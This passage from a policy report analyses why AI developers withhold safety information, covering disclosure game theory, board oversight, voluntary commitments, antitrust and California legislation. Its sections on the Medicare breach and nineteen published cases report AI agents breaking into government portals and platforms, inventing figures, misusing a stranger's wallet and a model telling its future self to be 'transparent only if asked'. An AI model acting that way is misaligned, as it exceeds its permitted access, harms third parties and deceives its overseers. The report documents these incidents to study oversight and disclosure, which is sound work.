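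*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats AI risk as a market failure. It values an AI investment as the expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty about that return. Harm to outsiders doesn't enter the calculation unless someone includes it, for instance because a court could make the company pay. Otherwise, publishing information about that harm has a cost, Verrecchia's c, and brings in no extra revenue, so the company has no financial reason to disclose it.

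Rivals gain from published safety information too, so each developer may do best if only the others publish. The table gives an invented example with two developers, A and B. A developer that publishes gains 1 in customers' trust but loses 3 in competitive advantage. Its rival gains 3 from the information, and outsiders gain 4.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A +1, B +1, outsiders +8 | A −2, B +3, outsiders +4 |
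| **A stays silent** | A +3, B −2, outsiders +4 | A 0, B 0, outsiders 0 |

If B publishes, A gets 3 by staying silent and only 1 by publishing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by also staying silent and −2 by publishing. Silence is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had published, and outsiders miss out on 8.

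If publishing earned a developer more than 3 from customers, both developers would publish without intervention. With the numbers in the table, both would gain from an agreement to publish, so an industry promise could work if someone enforced it. But suppose the information is worth only 1 to a rival, while the publisher still loses 3. If both publish, each ends up with −1, so both would prefer that neither did. Society would still gain 6, but the developers would have no reason to agree to publish among themselves. Getting them to publish would take a law or payment from outside the industry.

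Developers also face this choice repeatedly, which may make cooperation easier. Each could publish as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other stops. With the numbers in the table, this strategy is worthwhile for a developer that values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. A company that expects to win a decisive lead soon, or fears going out of business, may care much less about future rounds. Cooperation is also harder with many companies, because one silent newcomer can benefit from everyone else's reports.

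### When a safety warning reveals a lead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a program to help defenders fix the flaws. Competitors could also learn from the warning that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own program giving trusted users access to models for cyber defense. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's warning prompted the expansion.

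*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to motivate a model in which developer A tests its technology and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. If it does, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real and lets defenders act. It doesn't directly show how advanced A is, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival, B, can infer that A is more likely to be advanced. B then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, for example by starting a training run early. The confirmed danger makes speeding up less attractive, since B would also suffer in an accident, but the possibility that A is ahead makes it more attractive.

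The main quantities, with values chosen for a worked example, are:

- q = 0.6, the probability that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced.
- u = 0.5, how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile.
- b, what A gains from a warning, both from the reduced danger and from any outside reward.
- K_H = 2 and K_L = 1, what A loses if B speeds up. K_H applies if A is advanced and K_L if it isn't. An advanced developer loses more because it has a valuable lead.
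- C = 10, the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, which includes checking the evidence and removing sensitive details. The actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.
- x, the probability that B speeds up after a warning, which follows from the other values.

A issues a warning if preparing it costs less than b minus the expected loss from B's reaction. Advanced developers therefore report a share (b − K_H x)/C of their dangerous findings, and other developers report a share (b − K_L x)/C.

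If b = 2 and B never reacted, all developers would report 20% of their findings. A warning would then come from an advanced developer with probability 0.6, which is above 0.5, so B would want to speed up. If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced developer would gain 2 from the warning and lose 2 from B's reaction. It would also bear the cost of preparing the warning, so it would stay silent. Only less advanced developers would then issue warnings, so B would have no reason to speed up.

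The only stable outcome with warnings lies between these extremes, with B speeding up after half of the warnings. Advanced developers then report 10% of their dangerous findings and the others report 15%. Out of every 100 such findings, advanced developers make 60 and report six, while the others make 40 and also report six. After a warning, B therefore thinks it 50% likely that A is advanced, so it has no preference between speeding up and keeping its pace.

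In general, when q is greater than u, x equals b divided by a threshold:

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

Here the threshold is 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4, so x is 2/4 when b is 2 and 3/4 when b is 3. B speeds up after every warning when b is 4 or more, but never speeds up if q is no greater than u. The table compares b = 2 with b = 3 and adds a case in which A can also report in confidence.

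| | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 2, with a confidential option worth 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that advanced developers report | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Findings that other developers report | 15% | 22.5% | 19% |
| All findings that developers report | 12% | 18% | 18.4% |
| B's belief, after a public warning, that A is advanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 10% |
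| Findings that lead B to speed up | 6% | 13.5% | 1.5% |

### Subsidies, confidential reports and compulsory warnings

A government could raise b from 2 to 3 by paying developers for warnings. Developers would report 50% more findings, but the share of findings that leads B to speed up would more than double. B's belief about A would stay at 50%. An official who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and the mix of developers issuing them would not notice that the race had intensified.

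Ding finds that, without a subsidy, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident even though they sometimes make rivals speed up. This holds if a developer's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a developer would pay to prepare a warning, and risk speeding up a rival, only if it expected the warning to prevent more danger than it causes. This reasoning fails under a subsidy, because developers then also issue warnings for the money.

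In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a faster rival raises it by 4. With those figures and the values above, a warning reduces the risk by 1 point on average when b is 2, because B speeds up half the time. The benefit disappears when b is 3, and warnings make an accident more likely when b is higher than that. The safest value of b is 1.5. A small subsidy can therefore be useful if developers bear little of the harm, but a large one can be dangerous.

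A confidential channel works better in this model. Suppose A can report to defenders without B finding out, and that this is worth 1.8 to A, slightly less than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. Some advanced developers now report in confidence. The others still publish, but only if the extra 0.2 makes up for the expected loss from B's reaction, which is 2 times the probability x that B speeds up after a public warning. B therefore speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. If the government pays the same subsidy for both kinds of report, a larger subsidy no longer raises that percentage.

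A law that makes developers publish every dangerous finding does less well in the model. B could no longer assume that advanced developers were withholding some findings, so after each warning it would see a 60% chance that A was advanced, and it would always speed up. With the same accident figures, each compulsory public warning would raise the risk by 1 point. This supports sending some findings confidentially to defenders or a regulator. The argument doesn't apply to information that reveals nothing about who is ahead, such as whether a developer had permission to use the books in its training data.

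All of this depends on the values of q and u, which nobody has measured. Some evidence suggests that developers react quickly to news of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. This example doesn't show how developers would react to a safety warning.

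Ding also assumes that B learns about A's progress only from the warning. But Anthropic's April announcement included test scores, so competitors could judge the model directly. Developers also learn about each other from finished products, and the more they already know, the less a warning adds. The argument also requires that B can still catch up. If B had no hope of doing so, news of A's progress would discourage it, which would give advanced developers another reason to issue warnings.

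The belief is exactly 50% only if every possible rival has the same value of u. If rivals differ, a subsidy raises the belief slightly, but warnings and acceleration still increase together. Ding considers only one decision by each of two companies and leaves out reputation and liability for concealed dangers, both of which could discourage silence. The model also treats testing as fixed, but a developer that must report whatever it finds may choose to run fewer tests.

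## Where could governance have failed: in companies, in industry promises or in government?

Boards, industry bodies and governments may be able to get companies to disclose more, even where competition rewards withholding information. Calling the lack of disclosure a governance failure requires showing that they could have acted, or that someone should have given them the means to.

### Who decides inside a company

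Managers make most decisions about what to publish. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the risks of new models and recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the company's frontier safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release and that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety and security.

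A committee that can stop a launch can also require a fuller system card before it approves the model. But its powers cover safeguards and releases, and they give the public no right to see what managers told the committee or why it approved a model.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This legal form requires little disclosure. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, a public benefit corporation must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter promises more. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). A company can also give up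 the form, as xAI did in 2024.

Anthropic went further in 2023 by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. This makes the board less dependent on investors but doesn't determine what the board should publish.

Directors also depend on managers for information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. A board that expects this reaction may hesitate to use its powers over a smaller problem, such as a system card with too little detail.

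### What departing staff said in autumn 2026

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in October 2026. He spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), arguing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this is becoming too dangerous as models grow more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule.

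OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models and making sure they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed the company's safety tests, so its internal checks can stop a release.

Robinson's complaint was mainly about haste and isn't evidence that OpenAI hid test results. But haste still affects disclosure, because staff who must finish a safety report by launch day can only describe the tests they had time to run.

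Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

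Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Customers and legislators learned this, which they would presumably want to know, from an employee's social media post.

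Employees who speak publicly take a risk. In early October *The Wall Street Journal* reported the departure of three OpenAI safety researchers. In a statement reproduced by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), OpenAI said it had parted with them for breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, objected that OpenAI had explained too little. He accepted that safety researchers can't be free to reveal every technical secret, but thought nobody could judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its trade secrets or concealing unwelcome facts about risk.

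The problem predates these cases. In an open letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risk with governments, and none to share it with the public. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released them from the promise. Testimony from people who leave is valuable because they have seen the internal evidence, but it overrepresents critics, since people who are satisfied with their employer's caution have no reason to write about it.

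### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

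OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email described how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information. The agency checked that inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

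| Period (Australian dates) | Length | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Altman had met the acting prime minister in early September and reportedly did not mention the breach. OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October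 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers.

A duty to notify governments promptly could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. Better monitoring would have helped then. Breach-notification laws typically require the organization that holds the data to report an intrusion, but it can't report one it hasn't detected. An AI developer has logs of what its agent did and may be the only party able to detect the intrusion. The government was responsible for the last nine days, although a company that wanted a quick response could have called a senior official instead of writing to a public inbox.

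### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI had already begun to report its agents' misbehavior more systematically. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September others took over a German wiki page and used it as a message board. Outsiders reported this before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company promised a reporting framework in response. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out. The company also notes that the industry has no common standard for such reports.

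The first six reports, in mid-September, described cases including a model that left notes telling its future self to be "transparent only if asked" and another that invented earnings figures for a California county. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

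In one incident, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. The automated grader that scored its work did not consistently treat the behavior as a problem. In another incident, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to buy something during a test on 26 June.

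Late discovery seems to explain much of the delay in these cases. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which implies that it used to monitor less. The most recent case on the list happened on 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days. One quick report doesn't prove that the delays are over, but it shows that the company can investigate and publish in less time than it kept Australia waiting.

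Publishing a list of cases also does not replace telling the victim. OpenAI did not name the government website in the hospital-bed case. Omitting the name may protect a site that still has a weakness, but only if OpenAI has told the owner privately, which readers cannot check. The 19 cases do not show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies' agents. A developer that searches its logs and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, which is an argument for requiring all developers to report on the same terms.

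### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Companies could set disclosure terms themselves. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. One commitment was to publish a report on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of each significant new model. This commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a model without a report and still comply.

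*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 signatories on the eight promises, based only on what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

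The scores measure how far outsiders could verify that companies had kept their promises, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about that security. The commitments did not require companies to provide such evidence, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments do so.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more specific because they set a date for publishing safety frameworks, but by METR's count, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Companies that withhold sensitive details from the public are supposed to share them with trusted parties such as their home governments, but no official body scores compliance or publishes a list of who has shared what. British lawmakers could criticize Google over the late model card for Gemini 2.5 but could not penalize it.

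Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it can't control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). The pledge was in a published document and the company announced the revision, so critics could object. But putting a promise in writing doesn't stop a company from dropping it when keeping it becomes expensive.

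The industry's own body for safety work is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on safety practices and helps fund outside research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This deals with part of the public-good problem, but the information goes only to other members, and the Forum cannot make them publish.

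### Antitrust law and joint disclosure

A stronger industry agreement would need a common list of facts that every member must publish and a way to punish members that don't. Antitrust law makes both risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone such an agreement injures can sue for three times the damage.

The antitrust risk depends on what companies share and how. Courts usually judge an agreement on safety standards by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, and an agreement to publish test results to everyone would probably fare well. Private exchanges of launch dates, prices or spending on computing power are much riskier, because competitors could use them to coordinate. But some of that information, such as how much computing power a company gives to automated research, also matters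 for safety.

Punishing companies that don't disclose is harder still for an industry group. Its members might refuse to buy chips from, or rent computing power to, anyone who does not publish a system card, but in 1941 the US Supreme Court condemned a similar arrangement among clothing designers, who had boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court rejected the designers' argument that they were stopping a wrong. An industry group can therefore publicize a member's failure to disclose much more safely than it can punish the member.

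This became a practical problem in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down, and Constantin notes that Altman backed the plan. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

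The subscribers' complaint is about slowing down, which would give customers less for their money. An agreement to publish more would give them something extra, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat such an agreement. Still, the plaintiffs used public statements as evidence of a secret understanding, so company lawyers may now advise against even announcing a shared view on disclosure.

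In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators gave such guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress added an explicit exemption the following year, which suggests that companies wanted more certainty. Guidance shows companies what regulators will tolerate, but it doesn't bind a court hearing a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.

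Guidance looks sufficient for public disclosure because the legal risk is already low. An exemption would matter more for confidential talks about unreleased models. It would also be easier to abuse, because companies allowed to discuss what to disclose can agree to disclose little. A law that requires each company to publish the same facts avoids this problem because companies don't need to agree on anything with their rivals.

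### How California's first attempt failed

California came close to passing such a law in 2024. Its legislature approved SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish an edited version of their safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning about them. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required developers to be able to shut a model down, and let the attorney general sue over severe harm.

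Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who later apologized in Canberra, argued in the company's letter to the bill's author that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators adopted some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Much of the opposition concerned liability and the effect on open-weight models, but the disclosure rules were in the same bill, so Governor Gavin Newsom's veto on 29 September 2024 blocked them too.

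Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He asked three experts to help develop rules based on empirical evidence. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Their working group published its report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law centered on transparency, exactly a year after the veto.

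Lobbying continued, and in August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The first politician it publicly set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York still enacted an amended version that December. Opposition from companies plausibly delayed and weakened bills, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Newsom gave other reasons for the veto and the industry was divided.

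### Too few experts and too little evidence

Officials also need people who can read a technical disclosure and notice what it leaves out, but governments struggle to hire them. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that about two-thirds of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work in industry in 2021 and fewer than one in a hundred joined a government. With so few specialists, legislators depend on companies that have an interest in the answer to explain what a proposed rule would cost.

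Legislators need evidence of danger to justify a disclosure rule, but much of that evidence will stay in company files unless a rule brings it out. In the report that Newsom requested, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, because modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries count as evidence. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules designed to produce the information that later decisions need.

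A small calculation shows why a reporting rule needs less evidence than a strict safety rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. A strict rule would cost society 30 whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent harm worth 100 if it is. The expected benefit is 20, which is less than the cost, so the strict rule isn't worth having. Now suppose that reports costing 5 would reveal whether the danger is real. The government could then impose the strict rule only when needed, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 14. Subtracting the cost of the reports leaves an expected net gain of 9.

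The argument fails if the reports cost more than 14, if companies can fill them with generalities, if no official can understand them, or if officials would ignore bad news. Doubt about the danger counts against the strict rule, but it makes the reports worth having, because officials who were certain either way would learn nothing from them.

The federal government collected some of this information for a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

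### Was waiting prudent?

Defenders of delayed regulation have a reasonable case. The technology changes quickly, so a rule that suits one generation of models may not suit the next. The British technology scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that a new technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards, so governments could see what voluntary disclosure produced before replacing it. A badly designed law could also have favored large companies over small ones.

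SB 1047's threshold supports this view. It would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable in the world, unless the state had updated it in time. Newsom's complaint about judging models by size now looks well founded. But the extra year didn't solve the problem, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same number of operations.

Waiting is also easier to defend for limits on what companies may build, or liability for what their models do, than for reporting requirements. Limits and liability rules can cause lasting damage if legislators get them wrong. A legislature can repeal a useless reporting requirement the next year and lose little more than the cost of the paperwork, but nobody can later collect incident reports that companies never wrote. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age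 says the Medicare breach strengthened the case for it. The government learned of that breach because OpenAI chose to search its old logs and send an email.

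## Does the evidence point to competition or to weak governance?

If competition is the main cause of secrecy, the companies competing for the lead should be the most secretive. They should hide what a rival could use, such as a model's design, its training methods and the makeup of its data, and care much less about hiding their energy use. A company that stops competing, or whose methods rivals have already copied, should start publishing even if no law changes.

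If weak governance is the main cause, we would expect companies to withhold whatever is tedious to collect or embarrassing to reveal, whether or not a rival could use it, because nobody makes them publish it. We would also expect direct competitors to differ widely in what they disclose, since each company's managers decide for themselves. Disclosure should rise when someone with influence asks for it, even if competition stays just as strong.

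Lawsuits and security risks could also cause secrecy. A company that fears copyright claims would hide its data sources but not its computing power. One that fears attackers would hide whatever would help them, including how it protects its weights.

The cause of secrecy seems to depend on the kind of information. Competition is a good explanation for secrecy about training methods and computing power, and fear of lawsuits for much of the secrecy about data sources. Weak governance best explains the missing figures on energy and usage.

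### What companies say about competition

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models to explain what it left out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist at the time, told *The Verge* that week that competition was then the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that OpenAI kept its training data secret for much the same reason that it withheld the model's size. His statement is good evidence that competition mattered, because a company would normally prefer people to think it was protecting the public.

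Google gave a more specific explanation in 2025. In its answers to the index team, which appear in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it argued that a compute figure could help rivals work out its approach if they also knew the model's size and design and had a summary of its data. A common rule of thumb shows how:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A rival who knows that C is 10^26 and D is 20 trillion can calculate that N is about 830 billion. But a rival who knows only C can't tell a large model trained on little data from a smaller one trained on a lot. Google withholds both the model's size and the amount of data, so it could publish the compute figure and still keep the other two secret. It could also round the figure, since the index requires only one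 significant digit.

DeepSeek, which competes hard with the American developers, earned four of the nine compute points in 2025. It had less to lose from disclosure than Google because rivals can already see the size of its models from the weights it releases.

Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic described information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions. Each time, it used the same sentence to say that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property, and didn't explain how a rival would use any particular fact. Anthropic then published its breakdown of how it divides its computing power in September 2026, although competition had not eased, so it was evidently freer to publish than its earlier silence suggested.

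### Copyright suits and other legal risks

Meta's experience shows why a developer might stop naming its data sources. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as training data. That July a group of authors sued Meta for copyright infringement and cited the paper in their complaint. Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 without such a list. It had probably decided to say less before the lawsuit, but other AI companies were already facing copyright suits by then.

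Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a case brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A list of training sources can therefore be evidence that a developer owes damages.

The index offers some support for this explanation. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that scores rose on every subject between October 2023 and May 2024 except outsiders' access to training data, where they fell from 20% to 7%. They attributed the poor result to legal risk, because the data might contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. The fall itself is weak evidence because the two editions covered different companies and included only two questions on the subject.

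Fear of infringement claims is a poor explanation for secrecy about licensed data. A company that has paid for a newspaper archive has no infringement to hide, yet only IBM named its licensed sources in 2025. Google withheld the names of its licensed sources without giving a reason. Some contracts may require confidentiality. Lawyers may also worry that a list of licenses would weaken a fair-use defense, because courts consider whether copying harms a market in which the owner could have sold a license.

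Legal risk also affects reports about dangerous behavior. Wan and colleagues suggest that if a company publishes a model's risks, customers whom those risks later harm could sue. But all 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a developer in court by setting out who is liable. Fear of lawsuits can therefore increase disclosure when a document limits the company's liability.

Fear of litigation is not clearly a result of either competition or weak governance. A developer that hides a source to avoid damages it owes gains at the author's expense, and society has no reason to protect that gain. But even a developer that used the material lawfully could face years of legal expense if it named the source. A duty to name sources would address the concealment, and clearer copyright law would reduce the legal expense for lawful users.

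### Security and the withheld cryptographic attacks

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, *The Record* reported that month in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*

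The case for secrecy is strong here because publishing the methods could let others attack systems that people still rely on, and organizations need time to replace their cryptography. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic's other recent decisions suggest that its concern about security was genuine. Five days earlier it had published four papers on lattice cryptography, including a new attack. A panel of experts found that the attack did not break current US standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). In July Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that nobody had deployed. If it had mainly wanted to hide its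 abilities from rivals, it would have had reason to withhold these attacks too.

Companies also cite security as a reason to withhold much less dangerous information. Google told the Stanford team that it withheld the names of public datasets because attackers could use them for data poisoning, planting material in training data to change a model's behavior. This threat is real. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that anyone could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. An exact list of addresses could help such an attacker, but it is hard to see how the share of Spanish text in a training set would, and Google gave no reason for withholding the mix of languages.

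Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed in 2025 how they protect their weights from theft. If security were the main reason for secrecy, developers should be especially guarded about these measures. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can give the required level of detail with little or no loss of security. Google earned its point with a published framework that lists general types of protection. This shows that a developer can describe a sensitive subject in general terms, which is all that many of the other questions require, though it doesn't show that Google could safely publish the details of its defenses.

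### Energy, cost and use

Google's answers to the index are more useful than most because it often explained why it did not disclose information. It scored zero on 26 of the 34 questions about the resources behind Gemini 2.5. The table groups those questions by the answer Google gave.

| Google's answer | Number of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A partial description that didn't meet the standard | 9 | How it acquired its data; the number of chips |
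| No reason given | 6 | Size of the data; length of the final training run |
| Security | 5 | Names of public datasets |
| Protection from competitors, in two cases with security as well | 3 | Training compute; total cost |
| No standard method of measurement | 3 | Energy, carbon emissions and water |

Google said that precise and consistent measurement of training energy was not yet technically feasible. But the index accepts an estimate if the company describes its method, and Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide for Llama 4's emissions. Even a standard method might not have led Google to disclose its training energy, since it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's standard method for measuring training compute and still withholds its compute figure.

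Google could have made the better argument that a rival who knows which chips a developer used can roughly estimate training compute from energy use. A company that wants to hide its compute therefore has a reason to hide its energy use too. Estimating compute from water use is much harder, because water use also depends on the climate and the cooling system. A government that wanted to know the environmental impact of training could ask developers for yearly totals across all their models, which would reveal little about any one model.

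Google argued that disclosing the cost figure would reveal its research investments and product plans to competitors. This is plausible for a detailed breakdown, which would show where the company had spent its money, but less convincing for a single rounded total.

Competition is an even weaker explanation for secrecy about how people use the models. Google said its products were too varied for a single measure of use, but it did report processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month and having over 400 million monthly users of its Gemini app. It gave no reason for withholding a breakdown of what people use Gemini for. Anthropic competes for many of the same customers and publishes such a breakdown, even though it might show rivals which markets to pursue.

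Some developers don't disclose data about use because they don't have it. Companies told Bommasani and colleagues that only end users, or the businesses that build products on their models, collected certain usage data. This is a good reason for a company that mainly supplies other businesses, but Google, OpenAI and Meta run popular chatbots and can measure how people use them.

### How different kinds of company compare

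The index team also compared groups of companies. The averages below come from the 13 published totals. The last column excludes IBM because its score of 95 is far above the rest.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell mainly to businesses | 4 | 68 | 59 |
| Sell to businesses and consumers | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Sell mainly to consumers | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| Open weights | 5 | 50 | 39 |
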